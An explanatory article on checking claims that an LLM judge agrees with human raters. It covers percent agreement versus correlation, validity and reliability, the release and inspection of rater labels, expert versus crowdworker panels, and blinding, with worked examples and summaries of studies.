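# Verifying claims that an LLM judge agrees with human raters

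## What it means for a judge to agree with human raters

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that someone prompts to grade, label or compare outputs in place of a person. Researchers and companies often use LLM judges because language models write more text than people have time to read. They usually justify trusting a judge with a single number, such as 85% agreement with human raters or a correlation of 0.9 between its scores and theirs. Checking that number first requires knowing how it was calculated and what it measures.

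*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that made LLM judges common, describes two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Many judges instead answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply is toxic or a summary contains an error. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since 20 models make 190 pairs for every question, while single-answer scores can shift when the judge model changes. The prompt in any format can include a reference answer, which sometimes helps a great deal. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions in the 2023 study, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

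The prompt itself can be short. A sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, supplies the question and the response, and asks for some reasoning followed by one whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". (One number for three qualities is already a decision about what to measure, and not an obvious one.)

Researchers use LLM judges mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents judges as a scalable alternative to assessment by experts. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46%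 in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Most papers that used a judge reported no comparison between it and people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also describes judges that supply feedback to improve other models and judges that label or generate data.

### From a sample of items to one figure

Evaluators should run a validation study before relying on an LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. The evaluators choose a sample of items to grade, called the validation set. An item might be a summary, an answer or a pair of answers. Several people, called raters or annotators, grade the items, and together they form the panel. The evaluators then combine the raters' labels into one pooled label per item by taking the mean, median or majority, or by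 having the raters discuss each item until they agree on a label. They run the judge on the same items and calculate how closely its labels match the pooled ones. If the match seems close enough, they use the judge to grade everything else.

*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether language models respect the norms of research integrity under pressure from the prompt, followed this procedure on a fairly large scale. It used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to label 21,600 responses. For the human check, three people independently labelled 1,000 of these, 200 from each of five ways of framing the prompt, using the same rubric as the judges. The majority decision became the pooled label. GPT-5.5 matched it on 90.8% of 997 valid cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% of 973. No one read the other 20,600 responses for this check, so trusting the judges' labels for them means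 assuming that the 1,000 resemble the rest. Sampling evenly from the five framings makes that assumption easier to examine. It also let the researchers see that agreement was lowest for covertly worded prompts, which the overall percentage does not show.

To illustrate the arithmetic, the invented table below lists the scores that three human raters and a judge gave six summaries, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The pooled label is the median (middle) of the three human scores.

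| Summary | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Pooled label | Judge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | no |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |

The judge matches the pooled label on four of six summaries, for a percent agreement of 67%. This figure would have been different if the evaluators had made other choices. The judge matches rater A on five summaries (83%) but raters B and C on three each (50%), so a study with a single rater could have reported 83% or 50%. With pass or fail labels and a pass mark of 3, the judge would match the panel on five of six summaries, because its 4 for summary 5 and the panel's 3 are both passes.

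Summary 5 poses another problem because the raters gave it three different scores. Using the median makes 3 the right answer and the judge's 4 an error, although rater A also gave a 4. Adding more raters might not resolve this. Guerdan and colleagues argue that rating instructions often allow more than one reasonable answer (a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another), and that a form which accepts only one answer loses this information. The loss can change which judge ranks first. In their toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first against single-choice human labels and Mistral Small ranked second from last. When the comparison included every rating that people considered reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

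### Agreement and correlation

For scores on a scale, many studies report correlation instead of percent agreement. Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores, while percent agreement measures how often the two are the same. Suppose a second judge scores each of the six summaries one point above the pooled label, giving 5, 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3. Its correlation with the panel is 1.00, but its percent agreement is zero. The judge in the table matches the pooled label two times in three, yet its correlation is only 0.90.

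Medical statisticians have complained for decades about people treating correlation as agreement. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) gave the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double thickness of fat. If the readings are plotted against half their values, the points fall on a perfect straight line, but the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable because one is twice the other. Their main data came from two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94, but for an individual patient the smaller meter could be expected to read anywhere from about 80 litres per minute below the larger one to 76 above it, which is too wide a range for clinical use. They also noted that correlation depends on how varied the sample is. It was 0.88 among people with low readings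 alone and 0.90 among those with high readings, although the meters agreed no worse in either group.

An LLM judge's scores can correlate with human scores and still be much higher or lower. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 human experts rated responses on a scale of 1 to 5. On one dimension, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the experts' average, but the judge averaged 3.50 and the experts 4.59. In *FindLink* (2026), the judge's and reviewers' average scores for 12 systems had a much higher correlation, 0.958, yet one system, Hunyuan-7B, received 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge.

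Judges that correlate well with human raters can still fail a test of agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three expert raters per item on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six judges reached the required correlation of 0.80 with the raters' average, but a quarter of them (nine) failed a second test of whether a judge agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review that found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, advises reading correlation and agreement figures separately.

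### What the human labels stand for

Nobody can directly observe the coherence of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer. Human labels are measurements of these qualities, and they contain errors. Bland and Altman described the same situation in medicine, where the true volume of blood that a heart pumps is unknown, so doctors compare a new method of measuring it with an established one.

Measurement theory, which psychologists and other social scientists developed, separates reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error makes a measurement unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid.

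Judges can fail on reliability alone. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each on identical prompts. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent of them on MT-Bench's pairs of conversations, yet it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Switching off the random sampling that makes a model's output vary is an easy way to make judges consistent, but in their test on factual errors in summaries, the judges were still wrong about as often. Qwen's score against human labels was 79.4% on an average run with sampling and 79.2% without, and Llama 3.1's was 59.1% with sampling and 58.4% without.

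Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always preferred the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. They found milder versions of this bias among the 21 judges they tested. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs, but Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%. An even-handed judge would be near 50%.

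Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that keeps the same verdict even when the relevant quality changes to a thermometer stuck at one reading. In their test, a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves that quality alone and change it when an edit alters the quality. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only wording or style. Others changed the claim, for instance from saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin to saying that it does so in all of them. Under settings where the judges kept their verdicts on at least 90% of the harmless edits, they did so on 94.5% of them, but changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The test covers one narrow quality, and judges may be better at detecting changes in others. Repeated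 runs on unedited items would not have exposed the problem.

The human ratings need the same scrutiny. A judge's correlation with them is evidence of what measurement theorists call convergent validity, which means that a new measure moves together with an accepted one. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this evidence is worth little if the accepted measure is doubtful or if the two measure different things. Their example is fluency in SummEval, a widely used set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters saw five summaries at once and rated how well written and grammatical the individual sentences were on a scale of 1 to 5. Later researchers validated judges against those ratings but gave the judges a different definition of fluency, or none, and different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

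Disagreement among the human raters also makes a low agreement figure hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated model-written reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own and do not track human judgment. They may be right, but an alpha of 0.09 means that the human average was mostly noise, and Bland and Altman warn that when the old method varies a lot, even a perfect new one will not agree with it. The study therefore gives good grounds for not substituting these judges for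 the raters, but much weaker grounds for saying which of the two was wrong.

### Three senses of "verified"

Saying that a judge's agreement with people has been verified can mean that the figure can be recomputed, that it can be replicated, or that it supports how someone uses the judge. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the first two for science in general. A result is reproducible if the same data, code and methods give it again, and replicable if a study that collects its own data on the same question gets a consistent result.

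Recomputing a judge's agreement means calculating it again from the published human labels and the judge's outputs, item by item, and checking whether the result is the same 90.8%. This catches arithmetic errors, dropped items and badly chosen statistics, but not a bad panel, because it reuses the panel's labels. Replicating means recruiting new raters, which can give a very different result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, on the same 1,600 summaries.

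Whether scores support a particular use is a separate question, and the clearest guidance on it comes from the testing of people. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular purpose, not of the test itself. For example, a mathematics test may be good for deciding which course a pupil should take next but poor for judging how well the teacher teaches.

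For example, the judge that scores every summary one point too high has a correlation of 1.00 with the panel. Anyone with the labels can recompute that figure, and a new panel with the same standards would produce it again. A team can rely on this judge completely to pick the best of the six summaries, but if it published every summary the judge scored 3 or more, it would publish two that the panel had failed.

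## Finding out whether the human labels can be inspected

Recomputing an agreement figure requires the labels behind it. To find them, a reader can search the paper and its appendices, the code repository and the site that hosts the dataset, then email the authors if necessary. The reader may find a single coefficient, a file with every rater's label for every item, or something in between.

### What each level of release allows

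| Published | A reader can | A reader still cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A coefficient alone | Compare it with other coefficients | Recompute it or try another statistic |
| A confusion matrix (counts for each pairing of human and judge label) | Recompute agreement, try other statistics, see which way the judge errs | See which items the judge gets wrong |
| The pooled label and the judge's label for each item | Compare agreement across groups of items | Measure how well the raters agreed |
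| Every rater's label for each item | Measure inter-rater agreement, pool the labels another way | Tell one rater's work from another's |
| All of these, with rater codes, item text, instructions and the judge's outputs | Spot unusual raters, run another judge, recruit a new panel | Know whether the raters followed the instructions |

A coefficient alone can hide a useless judge. In an invented study, a panel and a judge each pass or fail 200 answers, and they agree on 90% of them. The counts might look like this:

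| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 175 | 5 |
| Panel fails | 15 | 5 |

The judge caught only 5 of the 20 answers that the panel failed. A judge that passed everything would also have agreed with the panel 90% of the time. Reporting the four counts takes one line and doesn't identify any rater or item, so there seems to be little reason to omit them.

However, the counts do not show where the errors fall, and all 15 missed failures might come from one kind of question. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024. One recurring concern about evaluation was that reporting only scores can hide failures on single examples, and the remedy they found in the literature was to publish results for each item.

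Pooling the raters' scores also removes information. In the earlier example of six summaries, a reader with only the pooled labels and the judge's scores could recompute the agreement and the correlation, but could not tell that the raters gave summary 5 three different scores or that the judge matched one rater more often than the other two. A file that listed the three human scores for each summary in no fixed order would show the disagreement over summary 5, but not that the judge matched one rater more often. Labeling the scores with rater codes such as A, B and C would show both without naming anyone.

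The item text and the judge's raw outputs matter because the judge may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew a claim for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. An earlier version of the study had reported that the hallucination rate of AI agents in a team rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when they broadcast their messages to one another. The judge may have counted an agent as hallucinating when it merely quoted a teammate's mistake. Nobody can check this, because those runs saved the judge's summary of each output but not the output itself.

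A later, unpublished version of the experiment had kept its outputs, so Rodrigues could have three new judges relabel them. With the original judge, broadcasting raised the rate by 0.265. With the new judges, it raised the rate by 0.200 when every mention of a wrong value counted, but changed it by −0.021, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when only values an agent asserted as its own counted. No human labels support the new scoring yet, so it could also be wrong, but others can check it against the saved outputs.

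### How often papers report a comparison

The search often ends early because the paper doesn't compare the judge with people. Yang and colleagues, who found LLM judges in 46% of text-generation papers in 2025, also counted these comparisons. They began with all 14,171 main-conference papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used three language models to classify each paper on four yes-or-no questions: whether it dealt with text generation, whether it used automatic metrics, whether it used an LLM judge, and whether it used human evaluation. They took the majority answer, subject to a check by another model. They then dropped tasks such as code generation, where running the output shows whether it is right, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers.

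In 2025, 16% of all these papers, or roughly one in three of those that used a judge, compared the judge with human evaluation. Over the six years, 433 papers used both a judge and human evaluation, and 254 of them (59%) compared the two. In about three quarters of the other 179, the judge and the people graded at least one of the same qualities. Most of these papers could probably have reported an agreement figure with little extra work, although the judge and the people may not have graded the same items.

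Language models produced these counts, and Yang and colleagues had nine researchers check a sample of 90 papers by hand. The model and the human readers agreed on whether a paper contained a comparison in 88.9% of cases. Two human readers agreed in only 75.6%, which suggests that papers don't always describe their validation clearly. The published totals are enough to rebuild the confusion matrix. The model and the readers both found a comparison in 66 papers and both found none in 14. In 6 papers only the model found one, and in 4 only the readers did. If the same error rates held for all 433 papers, the true number of comparisons would be about 273 instead of 254. The correction is small, but part of it rests on the 18 sampled papers in which the model found no comparison.

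The model was much worse at collecting the agreement figures. It found an average of 4.31 values per paper where people found 13.86, because converting the PDFs to plain text had destroyed most of the tables. Figures for overall quality tend to appear in the prose, so they survived, while figures for single qualities tend to appear in tables and were mostly lost. Judges do best on overall quality. In 70 papers that people read by hand, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. An automated survey of agreement figures could therefore make judges look better than they are. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using only the hand-read papers for the breakdown by quality.

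A paper counted towards the 254 even if it printed only one coefficient, so the share with labels that a reader can inspect must be smaller. No survey here measures that share directly. The nearest evidence is on how well papers describe their human annotation. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". Of 1,995 candidates, 1,603 described annotation in enough detail to analyse. One paper may use experts for one annotation task and crowdworkers for another, so the researchers treated each task separately, giving 2,667 in total. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then recorded 26 details of each task.

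Papers usually reported how annotators were recruited (90.4% of tasks), the annotators' expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). They less often released usable annotation guidelines (34.1%), stated the annotators' language proficiency (24.0%) or described any training (18.7%). Tasks in which people evaluated model outputs, the kind closest to judge validation, were reported in less detail than tasks that built a dataset, and the gap lasted throughout the period. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no sign of a substantial jump after the checklist and, if anything, the improvement slowed.

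These rates are approximate. On 72 tasks where people had settled on the right answers, the model matched those answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed before discussion (79.2%). The figure for guidelines is less reliable than most, because human readers agreed on that detail only 66.2% of the time. The readers' instructions also required a working link to the guidelines, while the model's prompt accepted links that might since have broken. The keyword search favours papers that emphasize their annotation, so the true rates may be lower. The 26 details don't include whether the authors released the labels.

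### Public datasets and their copies

A public dataset may still lack what a particular check needs. Narayanan, who found that one judge agreed with experts but not with crowdworkers, checked which of 13 resources for validating judges would allow the same test. The audit examined each dataset's current release, not the accompanying paper's description of it. The test has eight requirements. Two identifiable groups of raters must have graded the same items, and the release must keep each group's labels separate. There must be at least 300 items, with at least three raters from each group for every item. The ratings must be on a scale, and the release must include the source text and identify the system that produced each output.

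Only SummEval, the set of 1,600 rated summaries, allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels. Data from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, allowed a comparison of whole systems but not of single items, because one of its two groups supplied only one or two ratings per passage. The other datasets failed for various reasons:

- ChaosNLI, a collection of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, gives the number of annotators who chose each label but no way to tell the annotators apart.
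- HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain ratings of chatbot answers, include only the three annotators who agreed most out of up to five. Anyone who calculates inter-rater agreement from them will get a flattering result.
- DICES, a set of safety ratings, has 123 raters who all rated every item, but a single model wrote all the responses.

The score of one in 13 is low partly because the test is demanding. DICES, for example, would still work very well for measuring how far raters agree with one another. Narayanan's complaint about benchmarks that merge their raters' labels into one column is harder to answer, because merging removes the evidence needed to tell whether it mattered.

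Even the dataset that passed is awkward to obtain. When Narayanan tried to download SummEval, the original host refused access, and still did on 30 August 2026. Several copies exist elsewhere, but they differ. One keeps only an average score for each summary, so nobody can use it to study the raters. Another has 1,700 rows from 17 systems, where the original has 1,600 from 16. The column that looks like an item number identifies the news article, which all 16 systems summarised, so a program that treats it as unique will reduce 1,600 summaries to 100 without giving an error.

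Narayanan settled on a copy in another project's repository and tested it before use. The tests would suit almost any downloaded set of labels:

1. Count the rows and compare them with the described design, in this case 16 systems times 100 articles.
2. Count the labels per item (three from experts and five from crowdworkers) and confirm that each is a whole number from 1 to 5.
3. Recompute a statistic that somebody has already published.

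For the last test, Krippendorff's alpha for the crowdworkers came to 0.496, close to the 0.492 that SummEval reported. The experts' values for coherence and relevance, 0.554 and 0.397, matched the 0.55 and 0.40 in another team's paper. That paper's caption did not identify the raters, but the match showed that they must have been the experts.

### Asking the authors

When nothing useful is online, one can still write to the authors. Belz, Thomson and colleagues did this on a large scale for *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). They wanted to repeat earlier human evaluations of language systems, which requires much the same material as validating a judge. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and set aside 61, including those that needed doctors or other specialists and those whose raters would have cost more than $2,000. Public information was enough to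 repeat fewer than 5% of the remaining 116. In 59 papers it was unclear how many people had taken part, and in 37 what kind of people they were.

The team emailed an author of each of the 116 papers, asking for the outputs shown to the raters, the form the raters filled in, details about the raters and the cost of the study. Even after reminders, 71 did not reply. Another 16 could not send the outputs or the form, and 8 replied at first but then stopped. Only 20 supplied enough for the team to continue with their papers. Those who replied but could not help usually said that they had since left the post, often a graduate student's, and that nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers cited business reasons. *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (Reiter, 2023), a co-author's summary of the project, describes most authors as "unable or unwilling" to give details. Because 71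 never replied, there is no way to tell how many were unable and how many were unwilling.

Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Some flaws contradicted the published account. One paper gave a number of items that did not match its files, and another stated that the raters had done equal amounts of work when the amounts were very different. Mistakes in published figures made systems look better or worse than they were. In one experiment, the researchers had meant to randomise the order of items but had not. In one case, they barred raters who failed an attention check from further work but kept the work those raters had already done. In another, they used a preferred rater's judgments instead of averaging. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but these researchers answered their email and still had their files, so there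 is little reason to think that other experiments in the field have fewer flaws.

The team gave up its original plan and decided to correct and standardise each study before having two laboratories run the new version. Reproductions of single studies within the same project show how original labels can be useful. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated an evaluation of a program that detects errors in machine translation. The original researchers had documented their work well, but their rating software no longer ran, and the repeat was possible only because they had saved a working copy. Their script also contained a bug that discarded some labels when a sentence had more than one highlighted passage. Correcting it restored 54 labels, under 4% of the total.

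Two new raters then judged the same passages under the same instructions. The main conclusions held, but the share of program-flagged omissions that the raters confirmed fell from 36.3% to 14.2%. Plátek and colleagues had both sets of labels, so they could see where much of the difference came from, which the percentages alone would not have shown. The original raters had used the category for real omissions of trivial or obvious information 107 times, and the new raters used it 7 times. The two pairs evidently disagreed about whether leaving out something obvious is an error.

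Inspecting the labels can also show that an apparent problem had little effect on the results. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated a study in which three people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts. The original files showed that some raters had assessed about 80 items and others only 39. Loakman and Lin recalculated the original results on the 40 items they planned to reuse, and the average ranks of the three kinds of explanation changed by no more than 0.01. Three new raters put the explanations in the same overall order.

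### Reasons for withholding labels

Authors who withhold labels may have good reasons, but most of the reasons cover only part of the data.

Privacy can be a reason to withhold labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want fuller reporting but warn against pressing authors to collect sensitive personal details about annotators when these are unnecessary or unsafe to gather. Readers don't need such details to recompute agreement. All they need to know about the raters is a code for each one and, where there are two panels, which panel each rater belonged to. If readers could easily identify the raters despite the codes, as when the raters are three colleagues, authors can drop the codes and shuffle the labels within each item, and readers can still measure inter-rater agreement. If the item itself is private, such as a patient's conversation with a chatbot, authors can publish the labels without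 the text.

The same solution works when licences restrict sharing of the source text. If each label has a stable item number, readers who obtain the text lawfully can match the two. SummEval released its ratings without the summarised news articles. The copy that Narayanan used includes the articles, but its open licence cannot grant rights to text that other people own. Terms of use can also prevent inspection altogether. The audit left out a fourteenth dataset, ASAP-AES, because access is subject to competition terms that Narayanan could not examine.

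Test contamination is a more serious objection to publishing everything. When evaluation data enter a model's training data, the model's scores can rise without its abilities improving, and Dhar and colleagues note that secrecy about training data makes this hard to establish. Similarly, a future judge could memorise the panel's verdicts and appear to agree with people. Labels published under arbitrary item numbers, without the text, would teach a model nothing useful. A reader could still recompute every statistic from them, but could not read the disputed items, run a different judge or catch the kind of mistake that Rodrigues found. Publishing the text of a random portion of the items would make some of these checks possible while holding back the rest of the text.

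The cost of labelling explains why labels are scarce better than it explains why authors withhold them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put the staff time for labelling their 41 hand-checked papers at about €6,300. Other studies cost much less. Plátek and colleagues, for example, paid their two raters €180 each. Either way, researchers who report an agreement figure have already spent the money. Three raters labelling 1,000 items produce 3,000 short spreadsheet rows, which cost almost nothing to upload when the paper appears. Recovering the labels after a student has left may be impossible, and a partial release does not solve that problem.

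Commercial secrecy is the hardest of these reasons for an outsider to assess, because a company can cite business reasons without saying what they are. A confusion matrix would reveal very little about a product or its customers, but if a company will not publish even that, outsiders can only make rough estimates from the figures it has published.

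## Checking how the human labels were made

An agreement figure treats the human labels as the standard, so the next step in a check is to find out how people produced them. The paper, its appendices and the annotation guidelines should answer these questions:

- Who rated the items, and how much did they know about the subject?
- What instructions did they follow, and did the judge's prompt ask for the same thing?
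- How many people rated each item?
- Could they see the judge's verdict or one another's scores?
- Whose ratings did the researchers discard, and by what rule?
- How did the researchers turn conflicting ratings into one label?

Papers often omit some details of how their labels were made. When nobody knows who made the labels, it is safest to claim less for them. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared 17 automated judges. For one set of 150 labels whose annotators were undocumented, they reported agreement with the labels and did not call it accuracy.

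### Experts and crowdworkers

Narayanan found that one LLM judge agreed with SummEval's experts but not with its crowdworkers, which is the strongest evidence that the choice of raters matters. In SummEval, 16 systems summarised the same 100 news articles, and both panels rated every summary on four qualities. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, scored the summaries once, and Narayanan compared its scores with each panel's average. Both comparisons use the same judge scores, so any difference must come from the human labels. The table gives the correlations.

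| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The last column rules out random clicking by the crowdworkers as an explanation. Random scores would not correlate with one another, but each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. On relevance, the crowdworkers were slightly more consistent with one another than the experts were (0.613 against 0.595). Both panels would therefore pass a check of inter-rater agreement.

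The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores as badly as the judge did, so the judge's poor predictions are not explained by its being too weak. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the same model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. Starting from the largest model and the experts, switching to the crowdworkers therefore lowered the correlation more than switching to the smallest model did.

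To find out what the crowdworkers were responding to, Narayanan used eta squared to measure how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on the system that wrote the summary and how much on the article. With summaries grouped by system or by article, eta squared is 1 if scores differ only between groups and 0 if every group has the same average.

Two panels can each be internally consistent and still have uncorrelated scores. In an invented example, two systems each summarise two articles. The experts give both summaries by the first system a 4 and both by the second a 2. The crowdworkers give both summaries of the first article a 4 and both of the second a 2. Raters agree perfectly within each panel, but the correlation between the panels is zero. Eta squared by system is 1 for the experts and 0 for the crowdworkers, and these values are reversed for eta squared by article.

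The real scores followed the same pattern, though less neatly. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, roughly the same as for randomly shuffled scores. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% for shuffled scores. The crowdworkers were evidently reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. It might be the topic, but the data don't show whether it is.

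Researchers use SummEval to find out which systems summarise well. The crowdworkers' labels barely distinguish the systems, so they cannot show whether a judge distinguishes them correctly. Anyone with the pooled labels and the names of the systems can calculate eta squared in a few minutes, before running a judge. If the value is close to that of shuffled scores, the labels are unsuitable for ranking systems. Even if it is high, the labels need further checks, because raters could separate the systems on the wrong grounds, such as length.

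Narayanan tested two other explanations, a halo effect and length. In a halo effect, raters form a general impression and give similar scores for every quality. The crowdworkers did this somewhat more than the experts, but the two panels' overall scores correlated at only 0.068, so they did not share a general impression either. The crowdworkers' scores were almost unrelated to length, with correlations between −0.006 and 0.087. The judge did respond to length, but after a correction for it, the system still explained 37% of the variation in the judge's scores, down from 40%.

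The experiment covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and the prompt used Narayanan's wording of the criteria instead of the instructions that the raters had read. The panels also differed in more than expertise. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. SummEval reports that the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers after the first round (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49) but more after the second (0.71). Comparing the judge with the experts' first-round scores might help to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of procedure.

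Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. SummEval screened its crowdworkers, required them to be native English speakers and paid them about $12 an hour. The experiment does not prove that the experts were right, but it shows that "agreement with humans" means little unless researchers say who the humans were. Narayanan also cites a 2021 study in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked machine translation systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics matched the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did.

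In specialised fields, raters also need enough knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, asked dietitians and mental-health specialists which of two answers was better. The experts agreed with the LLM judges 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health; guessing would give about 50% in either field. Current models may do better than the 2024 models used as judges, but high agreement with lay raters would not establish that, because people without the training can miss the same errors as the judge.

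### One annotator or another

An LLM judge can also agree much more with one annotator than with another, even when both have the same instructions. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) examined 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made with a YouTube video as the source. Three LLM judges decided whether each video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. Two annotators then labelled about 100 claims each.

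| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 (102 claims) | Agreement with annotator 2 (101 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 94% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% | 90% |

GPT-5.2 had 94% agreement with annotator 2 and 82% with annotator 1, so the researchers could have reported either figure if they had used only one annotator. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted. The researchers think it was stricter about claims that slightly overstated what the video showed.

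The annotators labelled different claims, so part of the gap may come from differences between the claims rather than between the annotators. Both annotators had first labelled the same 49 claims to test the instructions, and they agreed on 88% of them. Comparing each judge with each annotator on those 49 would hold the claims constant, although the sample is small.

### What the raters could see

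People who see an answer before giving their own tend to move towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. If raters see the judge's verdicts before labelling, their labels can partly copy those verdicts instead of checking them independently. A rater who sees "correct" beside a borderline answer needs a reason to overrule the judge, and may not look for one when tired.

Blinding prevents this by hiding the judge's verdict and reasons from the annotators. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it in *LongDS-Bench*, a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks in which a judge marks each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. They picked 450 answers, with equal numbers from each of six subject areas and five models. Three annotators marked 150 answers each, following the same instructions as the judge. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The annotators agreed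 with the judge on 419 answers, or 93.1%. In 22 of the 31 disagreements, the judge passed an answer that the annotator failed, so the judge was slightly more lenient than the annotators.

The design has a gap, because only one person graded each answer. Nobody can tell how often two of these annotators would have agreed with each other, or how many of the 31 disagreements were human slips. (The published counts also contain a small puzzle. Xu and colleagues describe a sample of 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, but their table of results has 229 and 221. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

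Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, checked an automated grader without blinding for Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents analyse brain scans. They reviewed 272 items by hand against the grader's recorded verdicts and agreed with 96% of the verdicts. This is higher than the 93.1% from the blind audit, but the two tasks are too different for the gap to measure anchoring. The blind figure also estimates something different, namely how often people working alone reach the judge's verdict, rather than how often people who have seen the verdict accept it. An unblinded check is faster and can still catch glaring mistakes, but it cannot replace a blind one as evidence of agreement.

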